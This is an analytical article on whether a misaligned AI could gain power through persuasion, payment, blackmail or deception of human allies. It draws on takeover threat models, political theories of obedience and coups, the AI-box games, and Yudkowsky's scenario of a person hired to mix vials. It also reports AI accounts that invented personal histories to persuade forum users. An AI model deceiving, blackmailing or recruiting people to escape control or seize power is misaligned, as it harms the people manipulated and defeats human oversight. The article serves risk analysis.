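# Persuasion and human allies as a route to power for a misaligned AI

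## The claim that a misaligned AI would gain power through people

AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems hold lasting control over humanity's future and people can no longer reverse it. An AI system is software that can plan, write, speak and operate other software, but people staff laboratories, run factories, serve in armies, sign government documents and keep data centres supplied with power. To control these institutions, a system would have to replace the people in them or get those people to act for it. Many writers on the subject assume it would do the second, using argument, deceit, money or threats. The philosopher Nick Bostrom included social manipulation in a 2014 list of AI "superpowers".

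### Basic terms

A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) distinguishes misalignment from ordinary malfunction because a misaligned system competently does something its designers do not want. It is more like an employee who steals from the company than one who gives a bad presentation. Much misalignment would do harm without threatening human control of the world. Carlsmith describes a system running an electrical grid that, during certain storms, sends power to one town but not another. The second town suffers, but the system has not tried to gain influence or to stop engineers from correcting it.

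The alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses "takeover" in a sense close to the definition above, as shorthand for total human disempowerment (for example, in his 2023 talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*). Carlsmith also counts a world with no single machine ruler, in which many AI systems compete with one another while nearly all humans stay permanently shut out. Humans can also lose control without a takeover. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and notes that people can lose this ability through disruption alone, with no AI gaining it. Persuasion could lead to either result. An AI that flooded a country with convincing falsehoods might ruin that country's capacity to govern itself and still hold no power over it.

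A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a harm could come about, stating what each step requires. Carlsmith's argument has six steps. First, by 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power. Second, there are strong incentives to build and deploy them. Third, systems that would never seek power in unintended ways prove much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy. Fourth, some deployed systems do seek power, causing more than a trillion dollars of damage. Fifth, their efforts scale up until nearly all of humanity is permanently without power. Sixth, this is an existential catastrophe. Each step is conditional on the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply, and a reader who doubts one step can see how that changes the total. Carlsmith's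 overall estimate was about 5% in 2021 and above 10% a year later. Recruiting people belongs to the fifth step, and Carlsmith warns that moving from seeking power to getting and keeping it is far from trivial.

Persuasion means influencing what people believe, want or do through communication, honest or dishonest. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment. Hard power is control of armed force and of the physical means to coerce people. Persuasion can lead to hard power indirectly, because people who command force act on what they expect others to do. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of convincing someone that all the other generals support a coup, which becomes true if enough generals believe it.

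*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) restates the standard argument that a misaligned AI that plans well would have an incentive to gather power and resources, because they would help it achieve almost any long-term goal. Avoiding shutdown is useful for the same reason, as the blog Cold Takes notes in *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*. Carlsmith cites a small demonstration in which the AI company OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide and seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, yet the players learned strategies that depended on controlling the blocks and ramps. This is far from seeking power over people, and Carlsmith presents the general link between having goals and seeking power as an empirical hypothesis that could be false. Training might produce systems that never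 plan to gain power in unintended ways. An AI with a task due in an hour would also have no reason to spend years on a takeover, and one with poor odds of taking over might achieve its goal better by cooperating.

### How a person becomes an ally

A human ally is a person whose actions advance an AI's aims, whether knowingly or not. Carlsmith lists payment, promises, persuasion and coercion as ways for an AI to obtain human labour. Sorting allies by their reason for helping is useful for judging how far such help would go. Five invented cases show the range of reasons.

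- Deceived: a freight clerk receives an email that appears to come from head office and redirects a shipment of servers to a new warehouse.
- Paid: an electrician takes a generous contract to wire a rented building and asks nothing about the client.
- Threatened: a bank officer approves a set of accounts after an anonymous correspondent produces proof of an old fraud.
- Offered an honest bargain: the owner of a failing battery firm knows that the other party is an AI, gives it a site and a power connection, and receives a working design in return.
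- Convinced: a civil servant decides, after months of conversation, that AI systems would govern more fairly than ministers do, and begins to pass on drafts of new oversight rules.

The clerk, and perhaps the electrician, is an unwitting helper, someone who does not know that an AI is directing the work or does not know what the work is for. Such help is easy to get, but it covers only tasks that look innocent, and it ends when the helper learns the truth. The bank officer always has a reason to go to the police. The battery maker has to trust the AI to keep its word once it no longer needs a partner, which is hard to guarantee because no court can hold the AI to a contract. The civil servant might carry on without supervision, even if it harmed them personally, and might also try to win over colleagues, which would bring in more help but also make exposure more likely.

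These cases also require different abilities from the AI. Linch excludes "unskilled" coercion and payment from persuasion, and gives a robot pointing a gun as an example of such coercion. A threat or a job offer still counts as influence through communication under the broader definition above, but Linch's exclusion reflects a real difference in the skill required. An AI with a large stolen fund could hire electricians with an ordinary job advertisement. Measurements of how well AI systems argue are therefore relevant mainly to the cases of the clerk and the civil servant, and are little help in estimating what an AI could get through money or blackmail.

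### Helpful, necessary or sufficient

Writers on this topic often conflate three claims about persuasion that need very different support. The weakest, which hardly anyone disputes, is that persuasion could help a misaligned AI. Carlsmith lists persuasion and manipulation, along with scientific research, engineering and military strategy, among the tasks that give significant power in today's world to whoever performs them well. A human helper could make things easier for an AI by renting a building, opening a bank account or vouching for a stranger.

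The claim that persuasion is necessary for takeover is much stronger, because a single workable route without persuasion would refute it. Its best support is how power works today. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a study of how a small group of humans could use AI to seize a state, observes that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce, and that this dependence spreads power through society. The paper's main concern is that this dependence will not last. Once AI systems and robots can do those jobs, a ruler no longer needs the consent of the people who used to do them, and the same would hold for an AI acting on its own account. Carlsmith similarly argues that automated factories, laboratories and weapons are much easier for an AI to control than ones that need human hands, and that more of the world's infrastructure may be automated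 by the time very capable systems exist. A claim that persuasion is necessary should therefore specify a date, or at least a level of automation.

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, an essay from an online forum, explicitly limits its claim to a period in which an AI can shape beliefs at scale but cannot seize infrastructure without an unacceptable risk of detection and shutdown. The essay argues that the AI's best strategy in that period is to build broad human support first and leave more direct action for later. The argument is plausible under those conditions, but it depends on how long the period lasts. An AI that could wait might hold out for robots instead of seeking human support.

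Linch treats superhuman persuasion as more than helpful for a takeover but less than necessary, calling it a key capability in many of the earliest and most probable routes. This leaves room for other routes, and if those open later, persuasion would affect when a takeover could happen more than whether it could. The order in which abilities arrive would then matter. In December 2026, after new evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, Linch judged it somewhat less likely than before that superhuman persuasion would arrive ahead of fully automated research.

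The strongest claim is that persuasion alone is enough for a misaligned AI to gain power. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, another forum essay, comes close to making it. The essay notes that people already form intense attachments to chatbots, with traces of romantic love, religious awe and a feeling of intellectual superiority, and infers that a far more capable system could easily summon "vast hordes" of willing humans. It concedes that the people now affected are probably more mentally ill than average. Even devoted followers add to an AI's power only if they control something that matters, will use it when asked, and can overcome those who resist, some of whom will have weapons and AI systems of their own. Persuasion is therefore enough only if the people it wins over bring hard power with them or induce those who hold it to stand aside.

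"Superhuman" also covers a wide range of ability. Superhuman persuasion is persuasive ability clearly beyond that of the best human persuaders and not limited to one kind of conversation. Linch's reference points are Bill Clinton in politics and Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, in diplomacy. A system substantially better than such people would meet the definition, even without anything like hypnosis. People would still sometimes refuse it, as they did Clinton and Zhou. Arguments that superhuman persuasion would be enough to gain power sometimes rely on a much greater ability, close to control of anyone who reads the system's text, and the case for expecting that is weaker.

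### A few people or a mass public

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* also raises the question of whether an AI would need hordes of people at first if it could persuade the leader of an AI company. Winning over one leader is different from shifting public opinion. Carlsmith makes a similar distinction between human labour that an AI directs and "social influence", which includes steering political debate, lobbying against oversight and spreading mistrust between institutions.

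Winning over one well-placed person takes detailed knowledge of that person, months of patience, and a story that holds up when advisers and rivals question it. But a few allies can bring a great deal of power. Davidson and colleagues write that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The target might become a human proxy, someone who holds office, property or command in their own name while an AI guides their decisions. The proxy may even believe that they are directing the AI. Davidson and colleagues expect that a coup staged with AI systems the plotters wrongly take to be loyal might well succeed for a time, until the systems seize power themselves.

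A mass campaign needs messages that work on strangers, channels to carry them, and enough repetition to keep them in people's minds as the news changes. One person's refusal barely affects the campaign, whereas a company leader who becomes suspicious can have the system shut down. But public support turns into control slowly. A sympathetic public might tolerate AI systems in more and more offices, or vote against restrictions on them, but that would still not give the AI control of an army.

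Private and public influence also leave different traces. Private influence over an executive leaves chat logs, odd payments and decisions that colleagues find hard to explain, all inside one organisation where very few people can see them. Public influence leaves posts, advertisements and shifts in polls that anyone can see, but it is hard to tell a campaign from an ordinary change of mood or to identify who is behind it. AI may blur the distinction somewhat, since many copies of one system could each talk privately with a different citizen. Even then, the system would need only the skill of a good canvasser, which would not mean it could manage a head of government.

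### Evidence about a system that does not yet exist

Nobody has observed an AI takeover, and no public evidence shows an AI with superhuman persuasion in the full sense. The absence of visible attempts is weak evidence of safety. Cold Takes compares the risk to a human coup, which is hard to see coming because the people involved hide whatever would reveal it. The comparison is fair, but a danger expected to give few or ambiguous warning signs is also hard to disprove. Researchers can still test single steps of a threat model, using whatever evidence suits each step.

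Experiments provide the firmest evidence, but it is narrow. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans in live conversation. According to Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings…*, most of the work measured changes in attitude after 8 to 15 minutes, and expert debaters matched the AI only after the researchers had coached them and limited the AI to the debaters' message length. In a test of behaviour, AI raised nearly three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did, but the donations were fractions of a pound. Such studies can show that an existing system moves ordinary people a little, in one sitting, on a low-stakes matter, but not that anyone would commit a crime for an AI or keep its secrets for a year. Linch also finds little sign of comparable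 effects outside the laboratory, and so places current systems' overall persuasive ability somewhere between that of the median person and the median professional.

The laboratory figures may be too low, because ethics rules prevent experimenters from letting an AI lie freely. Linch cites a covert trial in which researchers from Zurich used OpenAI's model GPT-4o to run accounts on a Reddit debating forum. The accounts invented personal histories, including one that claimed to be a rape victim, and ranked at about the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. OpenAI had put the same model at about the 78th percentile in a test where contractors rated written arguments. The two tests also differed in other ways, so the gap only suggests that lying made the model more persuasive.

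Records of what AI systems have done outside planned experiments can prove that a behaviour is possible, but they are a poor guide to how common it is, because they contain only what somebody noticed. For example, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports a July 2026 incident in which an AI resorted to socially engineering humans. Formal models of secrecy can show how quickly the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know, but the result depends on betrayal rates assumed from human conspiracies. Written scenarios can reveal a missing step or a contradiction, but a scenario without these faults may still be very unlikely, and vivid detail tends to make it feel more probable than it is.

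The rest of the claim has not been observed, so it has to be assessed by analogy. Political theory and history describe how rulers, conquerors and movements won cooperation, and they can show that small groups have sometimes taken large states with ordinary human abilities. However, historians chose many of these cases because the attempt succeeded. The victors also had bodies, kin and a place in human society, which an AI lacks, while an AI could copy itself and work without rest. Carlsmith shows why such analogies need care. A popular one holds that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, and that a more intelligent AI would control the fate of humans. Carlsmith replies that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice, and that chimpanzees had no say in how humans came about, whereas people can shape the AI systems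 they build.

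## Political theories that rest power on opinion and obedience

Millions of people may obey a ruler who is physically no stronger than an ordinary person. Political theorists have long explained this by arguing that a ruler's power consists of other people's help. If they are right, an AI with no body or army would need to get people's help, as every ruler has, and how rulers did so would suggest how far persuasion could take it.

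### Borrowed eyes and hands

The French writer Étienne de la Boétie wrote the *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* around 1552. It was too radical to publish in his lifetime, so copies circulated privately. De la Boétie asks how one man, often a weak and cowardly one, can mistreat a million others. He answers that a tyrant has only two eyes, two hands and one body, and that his subjects supply the other eyes that spy on them and the other arms that beat them. He concludes that they don't need to attack the tyrant, because he will fall if they stop serving him.

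De la Boétie explains the obedience of ordinary people mainly by habit. Force or deceit brings the first generation under a tyrant, and their children obey willingly because they have known nothing else. Rulers also use entertainment and mystery to keep people obedient. After the city of Sardis rebelled, the Persian king Cyrus opened brothels, taverns and public games there instead of leaving a garrison, and never had to use force on its people again. The Assyrian kings appeared in public so rarely that their subjects hardly knew whether they had a master, and feared someone they had never seen. The Assyrian example is the closest to a ruler without a body, such as an AI, although the Assyrian kings had governors and soldiers to act for them.

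The people near the tyrant obey for a different reason, which is profit. Five or six men influence him directly and share in the plunder. Six hundred people profit under them, and six thousand more, who run provinces and finances, profit under the six hundred. The chain continues until millions have some stake in the regime. De la Boétie thinks it protects a tyrant far better than guards do, and claims that more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than were saved by their guards.

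The Scottish philosopher David Hume reached a similar conclusion in his eighteenth-century essay *Of the First Principles of Government*. He argued that because the governed outnumber their governors, force is always on their side, and the governors have only opinion to support them. Hume applied this even to military despotisms. A Roman emperor might drive unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion".

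Opinion in Hume's sense includes even the unenthusiastic belief that the present government is as good as any other that people could easily get. It also includes the belief that the rulers have a right to rule, which usually comes from long rule. Fear and the hope of reward are secondary. A tyrant can hurt very few people by himself, so anyone who fears him fears the people who would carry out his orders, and that fear depends on a guess about what those people think. Likewise, people hope for rewards from someone who already has authority or looks likely to get it. An AI with money but no public standing could therefore hire individuals, but on Hume's account it could not create general obedience that way.

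### Legitimacy and the ruler's staff

The German sociologist Max Weber put more emphasis on force. *Politics as a Vocation* (Weber, 1919) defines the state as a human community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Weber distinguishes three grounds on which people accept this claim as legitimate.

- Traditional authority rests on custom so old that people conform to it out of habit, as they did with patriarchs and hereditary princes.
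- Charismatic authority rests on devotion to a person whom followers believe to have extraordinary gifts, such as a prophet, a war leader or a great demagogue.
- Legal authority rests on belief in valid rules, and people obey whoever holds the office that those rules create.

Weber adds that in practice obedience involves strong motives of fear and hope. He argues that material reward and social honour bind a ruler's staff to the ruler. Vassals had their fiefs, civil servants have salaries and status, and a demagogue's followers get the spoils of office. Weber considers the fear of losing these rewards the final and decisive basis of the staff's solidarity with the ruler.

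Weber also asks who owns the tools of government. A feudal vassal brought his own equipment to war and paid for the administration of his district, so a lord whose vassals deserted him lost their weapons too. A modern official owns neither the money he pays out nor the buildings and war machines he controls, which makes the top positions in a modern state far more valuable to a newcomer. Weber observes that in the German revolution of 1918, leaders who came in by usurpation or election gained control of both the staff and the equipment. Someone who guided the holder of such a post would not have to build an administration.

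### Power, violence and robot soldiers

In *On Violence* (1969), the political theorist Hannah Arendt argued that most writers on the state, including Weber, had confused power with violence. In her view, power is the human ability to act together. It belongs to a group and lasts only as long as the group stays together, so a person "in power" is someone whom a number of people have authorised to act for them. Violence depends on tools and, up to a point, does not need many people, as when one machine gunner holds off hundreds of well-organised people.

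Violence and power usually occur together, and Arendt argues that violence then depends on power. Her evidence is that revolutions happen. Governments have always had far better weapons than their subjects and would win a contest of violence alone, but their advantage lasts only while soldiers and police are willing to use those weapons. In the Hungarian revolution, arms passed to the rebels within hours. When the student revolt of 1968 shook the French state, President de Gaulle travelled to Germany to see his generals. Arendt points out that he went to seek their support, and had to offer concessions for it because commands were not enough.

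Arendt concludes that no government has ever relied on violence alone, since even a ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers. She argues that only robot soldiers could change this "fundamental ascendancy of power over violence", because they would "eliminate the human factor completely" and conceivably let one man destroy anyone he pleased by pushing a button. She had in mind a forecast that robots would make human soldiers obsolete within a very few years. That forecast proved far too early.

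Arendt's sentence about robot soldiers concerns the ability to destroy people, and she goes on to argue that violence can destroy power but can never create it. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Weakening of Power Through Violence* reads the passage more broadly, to mean that perfectly obedient robot soldiers could free governors from their basic dependence on citizens' support. Robot soldiers might let their owner kill every farmer in a province but not make the survivors plant next year's crop. Whether the owner would still need that crop, or anything else people produce, is a separate question.

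Arendt also doubted that anyone could manipulate a free people by psychological means. She thought torture, hunger and organised misinformation could manipulate people, but television and advertising could not, and she cited the student rebels of the 1960s, who had grown up with both. Their example is good evidence that mass messages can fail. It is much weaker evidence that people could resist a system that can hold a different private conversation with each of them, or organised misinformation, which Arendt herself thought effective.

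### Obedience as a choice

The American scholar Gene Sharp turned these ideas into a practical guide to resistance in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). *How Nonviolent Struggle Works* (Sharp, 2013) is a shorter version. Sharp lists six sources of a ruler's power: authority, human resources, skills and knowledge, habits and shared beliefs, material resources, and sanctions (punishments). All six depend on cooperation. Even punishment requires people to carry it out, and a regime catches disobedient subjects more easily when most others obey.

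Sharp then argues that obedience is "essentially voluntary". A prisoner who walks to jail has obeyed, but one dragged there by guards has not. Guards can move a body or seize property by force, but most of what rulers want requires people to do something, such as dig a ditch, and shooting the men who refuse does not get the ditch dug.

Sharp defines consent so broadly that it includes people who obey out of fear, since they have judged that refusing would be worse for them. This makes it almost true by definition that all government rests on consent. A narrower claim remains, that rulers need people to perform tasks and that punishing someone for refusing a task does not complete it. This claim applies equally to an AI that works through threats. An AI that blackmailed a bank officer would still need the officer to approve the accounts.

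Sharp thinks individual refusal achieves little. In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990), he writes that when a ruling minority is united and the majority has no independent organisations, the rulers can deal with their subjects one at a time. Churches, trade unions, towns and professional bodies matter because they let many people refuse together. Someone who wanted to rule through persuasion might therefore gain as much by setting such bodies against one another as by winning admirers.

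### The price of a small coalition

Like de la Boétie's account of five or six courtiers, selectorate theory concerns the supporters a leader has to satisfy, and it is a modern attempt to calculate how many there are. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out at length in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, by the same four researchers, defines the selectorate as the people who have an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a democracy, the selectorate is roughly the electorate and the winning coalition is a large part of it. In a one-party dictatorship, the selectorate might be the party's members and the winning coalition a few generals and ministers.

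A simplified example shows why a small coalition is cheap to maintain. Suppose a state collects 100 million a year, the selectorate has 1,000 members, and the leader needs the support of ten. A rival also needs ten backers and can promise them the first year's revenue, or 10 million each. After that, the rival can pick a new coalition from all 1,000 members, so each original backer has a one in a hundred chance of receiving 10 million a year, worth 0.1 million on average. Over ten years, the rival's offer is worth 10 + (9 × 0.1) = 10.9 million to each backer. The leader's current supporters already have their places, so the leader can match the offer by paying each of them 1.09 million a year. The table compares this with a leader who needs 500 supporters out of the same 1,000.

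| Amounts in millions | Coalition of 10 | Coalition of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's first-year offer to each backer | 10 | 0.2 |
| Backer's chance of a place in later years | 1% | 50% |
| Value of the rival's offer over ten years | 10.9 | 1.1 |
| Yearly payment to each supporter that matches it | 1.09 | 0.11 |
| Leader's total yearly payments | 10.9 | 55 |
| Revenue left over | 89.1 | 45 |

Each of the ten earns about ten times as much as each of the 500, yet the ten together cost the leader a fifth as much as the 500 do. The comparison also shows why leaders with large coalitions turn to public policy. If clinics cost 30 million a year and are worth 0.11 million to every member of the selectorate, they satisfy 500 supporters for much less than cash would. The leader with ten supporters would spend almost three times as much on clinics as on bribes and still not satisfy them. This helps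 to explain the pattern that *The Logic of Political Survival* sets out to account for, in which autocrats stay in office roughly twice as long as democratic leaders, although democracies appear to give their citizens more peace and prosperity.

An AI's promises would be even harder to trust because a new ruler may discard old backers. The AI could instead pay ministers in advance to betray their leader, but that would cost more. Each of the ten supporters in the example would give up 10.9 million over ten years by defecting, so a single payment to each would have to exceed that amount even without compensating them for the danger.

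The theory is hard to apply where knowing whose support a ruler needs would be most useful. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, an assessment of how the theory works for autocracies, questions the value of its two central concepts in countries where formal rules for changing leaders are absent or make no difference. In such a country, neither an observer nor the ruler may know exactly whose support is essential, so an outsider would also have difficulty choosing whom to win over.

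### Coups as coordination games

Money and legitimacy explain why people support a leader over the years, but during a coup, soldiers may have only hours to choose a side. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* that they mostly try to join the side they expect to win. Tom Davidson explains the argument in Daniel Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Hardly any soldier wants to fight other soldiers from the same country, so each chooses based on what the others seem likely to do. The plotters' main task is therefore to make everyone in the armed forces expect the coup to succeed.

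Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which each person does best by matching the others' choices. For example, two officers, A and B, might both prefer the government to the plotters. If both back the government, it survives and each gets a payoff of 3. If both back the plotters, the coup succeeds and each gets 2. If they split, their units fight and each gets 0. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

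| | B backs the government | B backs the plotters |
|---|---|---|
| **A backs the government** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A backs the plotters** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The game has two stable outcomes, because neither officer gains by being the only one to switch sides. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will back the plotters. On average, backing the government is then worth 3 × (1 − *p*) to A, and backing the plotters is worth 2 × *p*, so A does better by backing the plotters when *p* is above 0.6. If A thinks there is a 90% chance that B will join the coup, A joins too, for an expected payoff of 1.8 instead of 0.3, even though A still prefers the government.

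Now suppose the plotters convert A to their cause, so that a successful coup is worth 3 to A and the government's survival only 2. A's threshold falls to 0.4. But if A thinks there is only a 10% chance that B will join, backing the government has an expected value of 1.8 and joining the coup 0.3, so A still backs the government. In this example, a loyal officer joins the coup and a disloyal one opposes it because each acts on what they expect the other officer to do.

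Davidson describes how plotters create such expectations. They seize a radio station and announce that they have the senior generals behind them, while avoiding claims too large to believe. They occupy important buildings so that what people see matches the announcement. Sometimes they call the top commanders to a meeting and declare that everyone present has agreed to the coup. Each commander takes the others' silence as a sign of support. In this way, Davidson argues, a tenth of an army can defeat a majority that would have preferred the old government but has no safe way to learn that it is a majority.

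An AI that could imitate commanders' voices or take over official channels might try to create the same impression without troops. It would need to know which officers watch which others, and the officers would have to keep believing its story until they had committed themselves. Officers who telephoned one another, or sent someone to look at the parliament building, might soon find out that nothing had happened.

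The game also leaves out people who refuse to join the winning side on principle. If A values losing with the government at 2.5 and winning with the plotters at 2, A backs the government whatever B does. Davidson observes that American soldiers are strongly loyal to the Constitution and expect the same of their colleagues, and that coups are very rare in robust democracies. A successful coup also does not guarantee that the country will cooperate. In one case in Ghana, discontent with military rule became so widespread that the soldiers handed power back to a more democratic government.

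### Obedience without consent

The social scientist Brian Martin, a sympathetic critic of Sharp, thinks that dividing society into rulers and subjects misses much of what keeps people obedient. *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* (Martin, 1989) gives the example of factory workers who could in principle walk out and start producing for themselves. But they would need premises, the police would evict them from anyone else's property, and their old employer could usually replace them. They obey because of a whole system of property and wages, which benefits many of them even while it exploits them. In a bureaucracy, almost everyone has both superiors and subordinates, so there is no obvious ruler from whom to withdraw consent.

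Technology can create dependence of this kind. Martin notes that a community able to feed and shelter itself can resist an aggressor more easily than one that relies on distant suppliers, and that telephones help resisters more than television does because they let people talk to one another. By the same reasoning, if a country came to rely on AI systems for its payments, power and communications, its people might comply with whoever controlled those systems without being persuaded. Such cases fit under material resources in Sharp's list, but Martin replies that they enter the theory as an afterthought.

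Martin still defends the theory as a tool for activists, who need something simple enough to act on and often understand their local conditions well. His later article *The Politics of Gene Sharp* (2013) reports that activists have taken up Sharp's ideas enthusiastically, while few academics have paid them much attention. This popularity is only weak evidence that the theory is true, and Martin's account of Iran shows what it can miss. Largely nonviolent mass action won the revolution of 1978–79, but the new rulers soon set up a centralised and repressive state, partly because the Shah's bureaucracy and military forces were still available to them.

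Coercion challenges these theories more directly. Arendt concedes that violence usually defeats power in a head-on clash. She writes that if Gandhi had faced Stalin or Hitler instead of the British, the result would have been massacre and submission. Surveillance makes organised resistance even harder. Arendt argues that terror works best when informers are so common that anyone might be one, because people who cannot trust their neighbours cannot act together. De la Boétie's advice simply to stop serving does not address this difficulty. A million people might all want to stop, but each knows that anyone who stops alone will be punished.

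Defenders of the theory reply that coercion also needs willing helpers. The critic Koen Koch objected in 1984 that modern states have accumulated so many sources of power that they could survive the loss of popular support. Martin answers that Koch overlooked the police and soldiers, whose consent the ruler also needs. Sharp similarly argues that fear of punishment cannot hold the punishers themselves together. Arendt adds that terror eventually undermines the state that uses it. She believes Stalin's successors relaxed his methods because they saw that continuing them would paralyse the country. These replies make a strong case that no ruler has governed by force alone. They give much less reason to think that a ruler needs many willing helpers, since a well-organised minority may be enough to keep everyone else too frightened to act.

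### An outsider with no army

Arendt argues that a foreign conqueror can easily dominate a country with a powerless government and a people unused to political action. Anywhere else, she expects the invader to look at once for a "native power base", meaning local people who will govern on the invader's behalf. An AI without soldiers would need such people even more than an invading army does.

Weber's three grounds of authority suggest which people would be useful to a misaligned AI. An AI has no ancient customs behind it, so it could use traditional authority only through someone who already had it, such as a monarch or a religious leader. Legal authority belongs to offices, and an AI could use it through a human proxy who held one. Charisma is the only ground that a newcomer might build from nothing by communicating, although Weber's examples are all humans whose followers also expected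 a share of the spoils.

None of these theories implies that the outsider must win over a majority. Hume thought a government very secure if the people who held the weapons believed in it, and both a small winning coalition and a well-staged coup can leave most of the population out of the decision. But the few people the outsider wins over are useful to it only while others obey them. If a general's officers learned that an AI was choosing his orders, they might stop carrying them out, and the AI would lose whatever it had gained through him.

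All of these arguments assume that people do the enforcing. Hume's claim that force is on the side of the governed depends on their numbers. In Weber's account, the ruler's staff want salaries and honour. In Singh's, officers hesitate because they do not want to kill their own countrymen, and in Sharp's, soldiers may become lax or mutiny. If machines took over the work of soldiers and officials, their obedience would depend on how they were built and who could give them instructions. Apart from Arendt's sentence about robot soldiers, these writers do not explain how a ruler with such machines might lose power, or how many human helpers that ruler would still need.

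## Social manipulation in the classic AI takeover arguments

The best-known arguments that an AI could take over the world start with software that has no body, army or office. Since the early 2000s, the explanation of how it begins to affect anything outside its computer has usually included someone whom the AI persuades, pays or deceives. In the earliest version, a guard lets the AI out. In later versions, people run a single errand for it, fail to notice its plan, or own the building that houses its computers.

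### The AI-box games

One early proposal for controlling a powerful AI was to keep it in a "box", a sealed computer whose only link to the world would be a text conversation with its programmers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, argued that people are the weak point of any such box, because an AI that thought faster and better than a human could make its guard want to release it. Sceptics said they could keep refusing. Yudkowsky offered to play the AI in a private chat lasting at least two hours, and to pay the other player, the gatekeeper, if the AI was still in the box at the end.

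He played twice in 2002, against Nathan Russell for $10 and David McFadzean for $20, and both let him out. After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down rules for future ones:

- The AI player may promise or threaten anything within the story but may not offer real money or make real threats.
- The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words does not count, and neither does handing over a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape.
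- The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the agreed time but may resist in any way, including ignoring the arguments or dropping out of character.
- The gatekeeper alone decides, and cannot consult friends or a committee.
- The AI player dictates the result of any test, so a gatekeeper who demands a cure for cancer gets one.
- Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree.

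Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because he thought readers who saw the winning argument would decide that it would never have worked on them. But the secrecy also prevents others from learning why the gatekeepers gave in. He later said only that he had used no clever trick and had done it "the hard way". He also disclosed three more games, played after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first and lost the next two, which makes three wins in five games. He thought these later opponents were curious about the game and had never really believed that an AI couldn't persuade them.

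Others have reported their own games. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, described winning as much easier than most people assume, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is a losing player's account. Players with a surprising result have more reason to write about it, so these reports do not give a reliable success rate.

Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They count against the claim that nobody could persuade a determined gatekeeper to release an AI, since a human with ordinary abilities apparently did so, but they are a poor guide to how a real guard would behave. The gatekeepers knew they were typing to another human and that losing would cost them a few dollars and harm nobody. A real guard would have much more to fear from releasing the AI, although a real AI could also offer real rewards. Few of the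 many manipulative people in prison persuade guards to release them.

The rules also excluded most of the ways an AI might get help. A player who could not pay, blackmail or trick the gatekeeper had to convince them, which is probably the hardest way to win someone over. Yudkowsky noted that if security were lax, a real AI could escape by persuading a night janitor who had a mobile phone. The box now seems dated because AI companies connect their systems to the internet and sell access to them.

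### One person to mix the vials

Outside the box, an AI would still depend on human hands. Yudkowsky took up this problem in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He imagines a mind that runs a million times faster than a human brain and gets through a year of thinking every 31 seconds. Waiting for people to do things would be like running a civilisation through mechanical arms that move a few thousandths of a millimetre per second. Such a mind, he argues, would look for the shortest route to fast tools of its own. He gives one possible route:

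1. The AI works out how to design proteins that fold into useful shapes.
2. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories that make the molecules and ship them, in some cases within 72 hours.
3. It finds at least one person online whom it can pay, blackmail or fool into receiving the vials and mixing them.
4. The proteins form a primitive molecular machine that takes instructions, perhaps as sound from a speaker attached to the beaker.
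5. This machine builds better ones, until the AI can manufacture things at the scale of atoms.

Yudkowsky suggests that all this might take about a week. After that, the AI would no longer need human help, and it would have no use for robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure.

The person in the third step need not be loyal to the AI and may never learn what the vials are for. A competent con artist could arrange the errand, so the scenario requires very little skill at persuasion, though it does require a great deal of molecular engineering. If one beaker cannot start the process, the AI will need laboratories, suppliers and staff, and a cover story that satisfies all of them for months. Yudkowsky presents the route only as one he happened to think of.

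Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter gives politics almost no role. He mentions AI systems that lead political blocs, but as one of several metaphors that treat an AI as a very gifted human. He thinks an AI is unlikely to stop at that level.

### Bostrom's superpowers and phases

Bostrom's list of "superpowers" comes from his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a guide for an online reading group, summarises the relevant chapter and gives six of them:

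- Intelligence amplification, which the AI uses to make itself more intelligent.
- Strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opponents.
- Social manipulation, for escaping human control, winning support and steering what people do.
- Hacking, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and also for escaping.
- Technology research, for creating weapons, surveillance and space transport.
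- Economic productivity, for earning money to spend on the takeover.

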